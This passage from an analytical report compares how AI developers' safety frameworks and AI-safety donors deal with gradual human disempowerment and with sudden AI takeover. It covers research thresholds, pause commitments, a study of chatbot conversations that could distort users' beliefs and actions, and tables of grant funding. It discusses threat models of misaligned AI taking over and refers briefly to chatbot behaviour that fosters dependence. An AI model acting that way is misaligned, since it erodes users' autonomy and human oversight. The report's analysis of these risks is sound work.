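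Google warns that AI able to automate research could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general, through misuse, misaligned systems or structural risks. But its threshold for this capability measures only how well AI does research, so a model that replaced half of a country's civil servants without speeding up AI research would not reach it.

### A threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how a company can track something that no single test captures. Anthropic added it in October 2024 because AI that can automate this research might bring rapid, unpredictable advances that outrun the company's ability to deal with new risks. *AI 2027* describes this kind of fast progress, but Anthropic also worries about sudden shifts in the global balance of power, which people using obedient AI could cause.

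A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace, probably because of automation, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each used to triple in a year, together they multiplied effective scale by 9. Two years of that multiply it by 81:

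(3 × 3)² = 81

This measures a trend, which is what tracking gradual erosion would require. Anthropic revised it in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted in the policy's change log that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". One question was whether to count a case where AI made research much faster but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant, and Anthropic decided not to.

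*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself, according to a document dated the day before. So Anthropic will use forecasts and judgement when it considers a risk serious enough.

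Ease of testing therefore cannot fully explain why gradual erosion has no threshold. Anthropic could, for example, track the share of office tasks that customers hand over completely, and commit to an outside review if that share doubled within a year. The figure would be crude and would cover only Anthropic's own customers, but the pace of AI progress is also a crude measure. The two cases differ because Anthropic considers fast progress a central danger and already has the data on its own research, while it would have to ask other organisations how dependent on AI they had become.

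A preference for testable risks narrowed even the threshold most influenced by fears of runaway acceleration. In principle, this threshold covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. Anthropic tests only AI research for now, partly because that is easier to assess.

### Rules on power and research on dependence

Companies also work on slower risks outside their frameworks. The most direct rules about power are in Anthropic's constitution, the public document that describes how its Claude models should behave. It forbids Claude to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. Claude should see itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts have always needed, and refuse to help as a soldier might refuse to fire on protesters. Such refusals would restore some of the protection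 that Kulveit and colleagues expect automated armies to remove, provided the armies use models with such rules.

Anthropic's scaling policy also recommends that, once AI can automate research, a developer should have to show that its own insiders, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Human coups rarely get this much weight in documents about machine takeover. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone.

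Both measures target people who grab power. A ministry that lawfully replaced its staff would not violate either one, and neither would a company whose shareholders gradually came to own most of the economy.

OpenAI treats jobs as a matter of public policy. Its June policy agenda lists "democratization" first among its five principles and has a section on the workforce and economic transition (OpenAI, 2026). The agenda sets out what the company wants from governments and places no condition on its next model. On a favourable reading, this is the right place for a problem that no single company can solve, though it also burdens OpenAI less than a threshold would.

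Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, measures how people use Claude for work. Researchers sort conversations by task and check whether people collaborate with the model or hand it the job. In about eight months, the share of conversations in which people delegated a whole task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% to 39%. The index is one of the few published data series that could show growing dependence on AI. However, more delegation does not necessarily mean more dependence, because people who hand over a task may keep the skill to do it themselves, or may be using Claude for work that nobody used to do.

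The study of chatbot use mentioned earlier, *Who's in Charge?*, looked for loss of autonomy more directly. Two of its authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They and two colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to classify about 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts, without people reading them individually. They looked for signs that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

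| What the conversation could distort | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

The rates are low, but chatbots have many users. On a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 77,000 cases a day. Severe cases were more common in conversations about relationships and other personal subjects. Some users had Claude write entire messages to a partner or relative and appeared to send them unchanged.

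Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, which supports the worry that competition rewards the wrong behaviour. Such conversations became more common over the study period, but the researchers could not establish why.

The study measured potential harm because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Claude's classifications may also be wrong, and errors are hard to detect when severe cases are so rare. More importantly for gradual erosion, the study assessed one person in one conversation at a time, so it could miss a tax office becoming unable to function without AI if each official's conversations were healthy.

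### Whether any of this can delay a release

A company could in principle use the research on disempowerment to set a condition for release. It would run each new model through the same set of simulated personal conversations and hold it back if severe cases were more common than with its predecessor. If the old model produced 20 severe cases in 100,000 conversations and the new one produced 45, the company would retrain the new model before release, as it would if the model had become too helpful to someone making a weapon. This test would cover only the personal side of gradual erosion, but it would meet OpenAI's demand for something measurable.

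None of the three frameworks requires a company to delay a model because of its effects on jobs or autonomy. Anthropic's executives could choose to do so, since its policy allows them to be more cautious than it requires. Anthropic's constitution and Economic Index don't oblige them to either. The constitution affects how Anthropic trains a model, and the Economic Index reports how customers used it after release.

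Thresholds have more force, though less than they once did. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026 it has committed to delay only if it has a clear lead over its competitors or if every relevant competitor can make a strong case that its own models are safe. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. Meeting the threshold for automated research in November therefore did not by itself stop development.

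Anthropic made the change because of competition. It argues that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect to drive gradual erosion has thus already led Anthropic, which takes both risks seriously, to weaken a safeguard against sudden takeover.

The other two frameworks make similar allowances. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Google may treat a misuse risk as acceptable partly because similar models with few safeguards are already available. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability. METR's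 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that eight companies' policies include conditions for halting development, but a company can write a condition so that it seldom applies.

Companies nevertheless hold models back. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that Google had at first kept Gemini 4 Argon from the general public, and OpenAI lost weeks of training when it paused that summer. No comparable delay over jobs, dependence or concentrated ownership is on record at any of the three. A company that wanted to change this could start with a modest rule, such as publishing an assessment of a model's likely effects on employment 30 days before release. The assessment would probably be inaccurate, but legislators and unions would have a month to respond to it.

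## Which risks philanthropic grants pay for

Companies have little commercial reason to study how their products might reduce people's influence, so much of that work depends on universities and donors. Donors now give far more to AI safety than they did a year ago. Figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the funding platform Manifund, add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice because donors also give through one another, and several of the 2026 figures are targets or estimates. The table shows the largest donors and two small ones that name slower risks.

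| Donor | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | AI subjects it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Frontier AI |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | International cooperation, capacity for safety and governance |
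| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | Extinction, limits on AI, freedom, fairness |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Left to its evaluators |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10m | Loss of control, misuse, power concentration, gradual effects on people |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Technical safety and governance, including governance after general AI |

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz is also paying for almost half of SFF's main 2026 round and helped to finance Lightcone Commons. A few people's views on gradual erosion may therefore affect funding for work on it more than the whole field's views do.

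### Coefficient's growth

According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

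Coefficient gives two main reasons. Many experts, and the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking, now expect transformative AI sooner than they did, perhaps within a few years. The foundation also expects a wave of new philanthropic money and wants organisations to grow now so they can use that money well later.

For the first reason, Coefficient Giving cites rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code, and the revenue of AI companies, although a critic could trace it to takeover stories, since *AI 2027* did much to popularise early dates. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that he doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as colleagues thought, but changed his mind as measured capabilities kept rising.

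The letter, dated March 2026, also warned that the foundation's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By September, that giving was on course to nearly triple. The best-known takeover stories had already been published by March, so they don't explain well why it sped up afterward. The July attack on Hugging Face is a better explanation, although Coefficient had started to speed up its grantmaking that spring and does not list the attack among its reasons.

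Funding for several other causes grew along with funding for AI safety. Coefficient's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026, and it also gave more to global health and farm animal welfare. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* mentions an extra $825 million in 2026 for the health and poverty charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. Berger concedes, however, that Coefficient still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its funds.

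However, Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is now staff time rather than money, and it expects to keep rejecting even good proposals so it can concentrate on its most important bets. It has responded by making bigger grants. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three.

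A grant officer who can handle ten grants a year will distribute $200 million if each is worth $20 million, but only $5 million if each is worth $500,000. This favours fields that already have organisations able to spend the larger sums. Research on gradual erosion consists mostly of small teams and individual academics, so it would be at a disadvantage even if takeover accounts had no influence on the foundation.

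Technical safety was recently in a similar position. Berger writes that the field used to lack both money and useful lines of research. Once better models made experiments easier, Coefficient published a detailed list of projects it wanted, and its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If Coefficient treats gradual erosion as it treated technical safety, it will give large amounts only after somebody finds an approach worth expanding.

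Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, invites founders to tackle "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", a description that fits gradual erosion. According to Manifund, grants start at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million, but Coefficient automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. This rule excludes a project on biased hiring, but a project on gradual disempowerment would pass if the reviewer agreed with Kulveit and colleagues that a permanent loss of human influence is a catastrophe. Coefficient's earlier call on AI governance, which offered $200,000 to $2 million a year according to *Request for Proposals*, was also limited to catastrophic risks from AI.

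Tom Davidson, who argued against giving erosion priority, worked on AI strategy at Coefficient until 2025, so a reviewer there might well have heard his case. This suggests that a low share of funding for erosion could reflect an argument about the risk rather than ignorance of it, though it does not show that Davidson's view affected any grant.

Coefficient funds work on slower changes under global health and wellbeing, so anyone who searched only its safety grants would miss it. In 2026 it offered $10 million to $30 million in total for projects to improve health and economic outcomes in a world that AI might transform, according to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026). Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) adds that the call covers projects on "understanding, governing, and preparing for" AI's effects on society. The upper figure is about 3% of what Coefficient expected to commit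 to AI safety that year.

### Donors with a stake in AI

Further growth depends partly on the companies whose products the grantees study. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) linked the next round of safety funding to the stock-market listings of AI companies, and Anthropic has since gone public. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen to the field if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who finances SFF, have much of their wealth tied to AI, as do the OpenAI Foundation and employees of AI companies.

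This gives critics another possible explanation for the neglect of gradual erosion that does not involve stories. A donor with AI shares can fund alignment research without threatening their value, since safer models may sell better. Taxes on AI, or rules that keep people in jobs a machine could do, would directly reduce AI companies' profits.

The donors' behaviour only partly fits this suspicion. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, none of which AI companies' shareholders would welcome. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that by default it would give any shares it acquired by investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The rule does not cover its donors' other investments. Astralis goes further and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees.

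### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's tracks

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives mainly to reduce existential risk from AI. It set up two specialised tracks in its 2024 round, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The Freedom Track covers how people can "avoid concentrations of authority", and the Fairness Track covers how AI could "empower the disempowered". SFF, best known for its concern about extinction, was therefore already inviting proposals on slower, more political risks before *Gradual Disempowerment* came out.

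Each SFF evaluator estimates how much good another dollar to each applicant would do at different levels of funding. The donor makes a similar estimate of how useful it would be to follow each evaluator's advice, and software combines the estimates into recommended grants. Evaluators whom the donor trusts more therefore direct more money. SFF adds a simulated evaluator that averages the views of the real ones.

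In 2025 this process produced recommendations worth $34.33 million. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* divides them by what applicants said their projects were for:

| Aim of the application | Recommended in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fairness nor freedom | $18.91m | 55% |
| Both | $10.71m | 31% |
| Fairness only | $3.60m | 10% |
| Freedom only | $1.11m | 3% |

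For the main 2026 round, which recommended $63.13 million, Manifund gives a breakdown by the evaluators who chose the grants. SFF published the same kind of breakdown for 2025, which makes a like-for-like comparison possible:

| Evaluators who chose the grants | 2025 | Share | 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $14.97m | 44% | $13.49m | 21% |
| Freedom Track | $13.99m | 41% | $31.22m | 49% |
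| Fairness Track | $1.80m | 5% | $8.02m | 13% |
| Simulated average | $3.58m | 10% | $10.40m | 16% |

Measured by evaluators in both years, freedom funding rose from $13.99 million in 2025 to $31.22 million in 2026, slightly more than doubling while the whole round grew by 84%. Comparing the Freedom Track's $31.22 million with the $1.11 million for freedom-only applications in 2025 gives a 28-fold increase, but that comparison uses different measures for the two years.

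Even the like-for-like figures are a poor guide to which risks the money addressed, because evaluators in any track may support any eligible application. In 2025, for example, SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Freedom Track evaluators recommended $1,561,000 of that. Main Track evaluators recommended only $46,000, perhaps because two of the six were MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon. Classifying grants by track would therefore put nearly all of MIRI's grant under freedom.

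The Freedom Track's growth may also reflect confidence in its evaluators more than interest in its subject. SFF expected the track to direct $2 million to $4 million each year, but it directed several times that amount in both years. Tallinn was the only donor in 2025, while in 2026 Tallinn provided $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million.

Sorting by applicants' aims also has a weakness, because applicants chose which tracks to flag, and a project that claimed both aims could hope to interest two more groups of evaluators without giving anything up. That may be one reason applications with both aims received almost ten times as much as those aimed at freedom alone.

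Even a complete count of Freedom Track grants would not measure support for work on gradual erosion, because the track is mainly about power concentration. For example, a project to stop a general from seizing power with automated police would fit the track very well but would not make anyone less dependent on AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a Freedom Track evaluator in 2025, thinks some remedies for concentrated power would make gradual disempowerment more likely.

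One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) smaller rounds in 2026 offered $2 million to $4 million for research on human self-enhancement, including ways to raise human intelligence. SFF justifies this partly as a way for people "to keep pace with AI, both economically and ecologically". This directly addresses the fear that people will lose influence because machines do everything better, although few writers on gradual disempowerment would make it their first remedy.

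### Sorting large grants by risk

Sorting grants by what the recipients do avoids some of these problems. The table covers SFF's ten largest recommendations in 2025 and six large Coefficient grants from 2025 and 2026 whose size is public. A grant counts under one risk if the recipient works mainly on that risk, and under "several" if the recipient covers more than one or supplies people or information to the whole field. Alignment research counts as work on takeover.

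| Risk | SFF, ten largest in 2025 | Coefficient, six large grants |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | $4.8m: AI Futures Project, MIRI, Palisade Research | $230m: Resolution, Redwood Research |
| Misuse | $1.5m: SecureDNA | None |
| Several | $6.7m: AI Policy Institute, Lightcone Infrastructure, RAND, PIBBSS, FAR.AI, Tarbell Center | $115m: Epoch AI, BlueDot Impact, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an institute for mathematicians |
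| Gradual erosion | None | None |
| Present harms | None | None |
| Total | $13.0m | $345m |

No grant in either column is mainly about gradual erosion. Grants mainly about takeover make up 37% of the SFF money and 67% of the Coefficient money. If every grant in the "several" row also counted as takeover, the shares would be 88% and 100%. How to classify mixed grants is therefore the decision that affects the result most, at least for SFF, and careful researchers could reach very different figures from the same list.

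Most mixed grants are for general support, so the recipient decides how to spend them. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* reports that Coefficient gave that think tank $11.5 million over two years for general support, and lists its subjects as AI policy and standards, the governance of computing power, and international governance. Any of these could concern takeover, misuse or rivalry between states. Epoch AI is using part of its grant for new programmes on the economics of AI, which might produce some of the best data on whether people are losing their place in the economy. If a tenth of the $68 million went to such work, that would be about $2.3 million a year.

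That would be more than three times what SFF recommended in 2025 for the research group most closely associated with gradual disempowerment, Jan Kulveit's Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group. SFF recommended $706,000 for the group, the seventeenth-largest recommendation and about 2% of the round. The group could collect $306,000 of this only if other donors also contributed. It also works on alignment, so not all the money was for research on gradual erosion. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, received the largest recommendation, $2,035,000.

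The comparison is consistent with the critics' complaint about shares, but it doesn't establish crowding out. Kulveit's group did get money, almost all of it from Freedom Track evaluators, in a round funded by a donor worried about extinction. The AI Futures Project may have asked for more money or had a larger staff. The Coefficient column also isn't a random sample, since three of its four largest grants come from a post the foundation used to show how ambitious it had become.

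Counting alignment research only as takeover work also assumes that it would do little against gradual erosion. Davidson disputes this assumption. If Davidson is right, the $230 million for Resolution and Redwood helps with both risks, and the empty row in the table is misleading.

Adding the table's columns together could also count the same work twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the supporters of one organisation's expansion. Most of SFF's $919,000 for FAR.AI was a pledge to match other donations, so part of it depended on what other donors gave.

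Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects projects from four fellowship programmes that train AI safety researchers and labels each project by theme. The same method could show more of what general grants fund, because project descriptions are much more specific than "general support" about what somebody will study. However, they leave out the salaries, offices and senior staff that account for much of a large grant.

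### Donors that name slower risks

The GTR AI Safety Fund has the most explicit interest in gradual change. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to it in September 2026, for use over three to seven years. Its six listed subjects are loss of control, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, power concentration, international agreements, and AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour. Nobody has promised to divide the money equally among them, but an equal split would give gradual effects between €1.2 million and €2.8 million a year. The term "gradual effects" could mean children's attachment to chatbots or citizens' loss of political leverage.

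The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 and includes "post-AGI governance" in its remit. This means governing a world that already has general AI, where gradual disempowerment is one of the main problems. The fund began with about $1 million and had published no grants by November. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that open applications turn up projects that nobody would have thought to request. Most larger donors look for grantees themselves, so open applications could help a subject that has no agreed research programme.

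The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered up to $4 million in 2024 for projects against AI-driven power concentration. It lists eight grants for 2025, worth $7.08 million in total, the largest of which was $2.3 million for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. Foresight Institute is similarly concerned that AI could centralise computing resources, talent and decisions. Its response, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, is a network of independent research hubs, with grants typically worth $30,000 to $100,000.

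A much larger sum may come from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation treats AI's economic effects as part of its work on resilience, but is building a separate programme for them because it expects the transition to be so large. If the programme paid only for retraining, it would reduce a present harm. Research on what happens to democracy when governments no longer need workers' taxes would address gradual erosion, though it would be odd for OpenAI's largest charitable shareholder to fund it.

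Some people who write about either risk also help donors choose what to fund. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who argued that small disruptions could accumulate into catastrophe, and Bálint Gyevnár, who studied the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, were evaluators for SFF's Fairness Track in 2025. The track's evaluators directed $1.8 million in total. Lightcone Commons expects to advise on about $45 million in its first round. Its fifteen evaluators include Yudkowsky, Soares and Scott Alexander, and these three wrote much of the best-known work on sudden takeover.

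Writers who become prominent by describing a takeover gain a say in where the money goes, which is a more concrete link between stories and grants than anything in the theory of availability. However, Mowshowitz is on the same list and has defended taking gradual disempowerment seriously. Lightcone Commons had published no results by the start of November, so it is not yet known whether its evaluators favour their own side.

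### The Humanity AI coalition

Foundations that care about present harms have mostly organised separately. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, has $500 million to spend over five years. Cummings (2026) reports in *Humanity AI's $500M Coalition Just Made Its First $18M Bet* that the coalition announced its first grants in May 2026. Nine organisations received $500,000 each, and a civic project led by the research institute Data & Society received $3 million. These grants total $7.5 million, so the $18 million in the article's title probably includes a $10 million open call planned for that summer.

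According to Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M*, the coalition pays for "the social, political, and institutional response to AI", not technical alignment research. Its priorities are almost the reverse of Coefficient's, so the two are very unlikely to have competed for the same money.

Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year is about a tenth of what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026, so critics can fairly say that present harms get a small share of the combined total. But the coalition made its first grants three years after the pause letter and the extinction statement, so donors did not abandon present harms when takeover risk became widely known. Showing that takeover risk crowded out this funding would require evidence that the ten foundations would otherwise have pledged more than $500 million, or that some donor switched from the coalition's kind of work to Coefficient's.

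The coalition may also be paying for research on gradual erosion without using the term. A study of how automated decisions weaken local democracy, for example, would fit its interest in political institutions and address the kind of problem Kulveit and colleagues describe. Manifund's digest of AI safety donors does not list the coalition, so a count based on the digest would omit any such study it funded.

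The OpenAI Foundation also funds community work outside its safety programme. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits working in local services, the arts or journalism. The money is meant to help them explore AI and have a say in its use. It might make some communities better at dealing with AI and others more dependent on it. Because the grants are unrestricted, the foundation's list of them can't show which effect they will have.

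### Paying for journalists, advisers and witnesses

Accounts of AI risk may influence what donors fund, and donors also fund work that spreads those accounts. This could make a funding pattern reinforce itself. A foundation worried about takeover pays for articles, films and policy staff. These persuade other people that takeover is the main danger, and some of those people then become donors or officials.

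The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is the best-documented case. In *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, Tani (2026) describes it as close to the AI safety movement and reports that it has pledged to spend $10 million on news coverage of AI by the end of 2027. SFF recommended $783,000 for the centre in 2025. But a Tarbell fellow also wrote the CBS News article on gradual disempowerment, so money from AI safety donors has helped bring the neglected risk to a national audience.

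FLI finances videos and other media through its Digital Media Accelerator. In September 2026 it said it would prioritize content on the industry's "race-to-replace", growing harms from advanced systems, and loss of control. The first is close to gradual erosion. In 2025 FLI also gave $1 million, a seventh of the grant money on its list for that year, to HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company.

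Other grants are less specific about the message they fund. Grantable's *Building Capacity to Address Risks from Transformative AI Grant* includes among its purposes contributing to "the discourse about transformative AI and its possible effects, positive and negative". That could cover an essay on deception by AI models or one on the future of work. To find out whether a donor prefers one kind of story, researchers would have to compare what grantees produced with the money with what they had written before.

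Policy staff may have more influence than journalists because they help write the questions and the bills. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) had paid for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics objected that a single donor's concern about distant catastrophes was shaping the advice legislators received. The fellows' influence is hard to measure because one who drafts a clause on model testing is unlikely to leave a public record of it.

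Three of the five witnesses at the Senate's rogue AI hearing came from organisations funded by AI safety donors. SFF recommended $548,000 for METR and $2,035,000 for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in 2025, and GTR has previously funded Apollo Research. The committee had good reason to invite these witnesses, but years of grants had helped build their expertise before the attack made it useful. A research group with similar funding to study dependence on AI would also have had findings to offer.

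Kingdon's theory predicts much the same effect. Donors can rarely cause an incident or an election, but they can decide whose proposals are ready when one arrives. If their influence works this way, the main effect of today's grants on gradual erosion may not appear until a crisis leads legislators to ask about it and few people have an answer.

Grant lists leave out some of the money meant to influence policy, such as donations to political candidates. In *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) reported in October on election spending by AI safety supporters. A donor might want to prevent an AI takeover, protect children or stop job losses. Election records show how much the donor gave but not which risk they had in mind, and campaign advertisements need not mention it either.

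### What unpublished grants hide

Coefficient's public database leaves out much of its AI giving. In the autumn of 2026, it listed 88 grants for the year from the two relevant funds, worth $286.9 million. Coefficient had committed more than that in August alone. Manifund points out that the database omitted the $160 million for Resolution and the grants to Redwood and the mathematicians' institute. Someone who relied on the database would miss Coefficient's largest ever grant for alignment research and underestimate the share of its funding that goes to takeover risks.

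The grants missing from public records might also include work on other risks. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but it had published no list by November. Longview moves much of its money through recommendations to private donors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which fills urgent funding gaps, has given an estimated $47 million since 2023, but Manifund's records itemise only 9% of it. The missing grants may differ from the public ones, since donors may keep a grant private because its subject is politically sensitive.

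Public records also change after publication. Manifund found that the recorded 2025 total for one of Coefficient's funds fell from $97.0 million in mid-September 2026 to $85.0 million two weeks later, apparently because the foundation had redated or recategorized some grants. Researchers tracking a risk's share of funding over time should save a copy of the grant list and recode earlier years whenever it changes.

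The most serious gap is the lack of information about rejected proposals, which could provide the most direct evidence of crowding out. SFF's operating company admitted in September that it had not arranged some grants its evaluators had recommended. Without a list of those applications, outsiders can't tell whether any concerned gradual erosion or why they failed.

Data from grantmaking.ai, a small fund housed at Manifund, come closer to what a researcher would need. In 2026, the fund received 581 applications, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects shared $1 million. At least 58 endorsed applications therefore got nothing. If reviewers had rated erosion and takeover proposals equally highly but the erosion proposals had gone unfunded more often, that would suggest donors preferred takeover proposals for some reason other than quality.

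Suppose reviewers had endorsed 40 applications on takeover and 10 on erosion, and donors had supported 16 of the takeover applications and 2 of the erosion ones. The success rates would be 40% and 20%. Two more successful erosion applications would have closed the gap, so in a fund of this size it could easily arise by chance, even if donors had no preference. Coefficient receives far more proposals and could run the comparison on its own records without publishing the names of rejected applicants.
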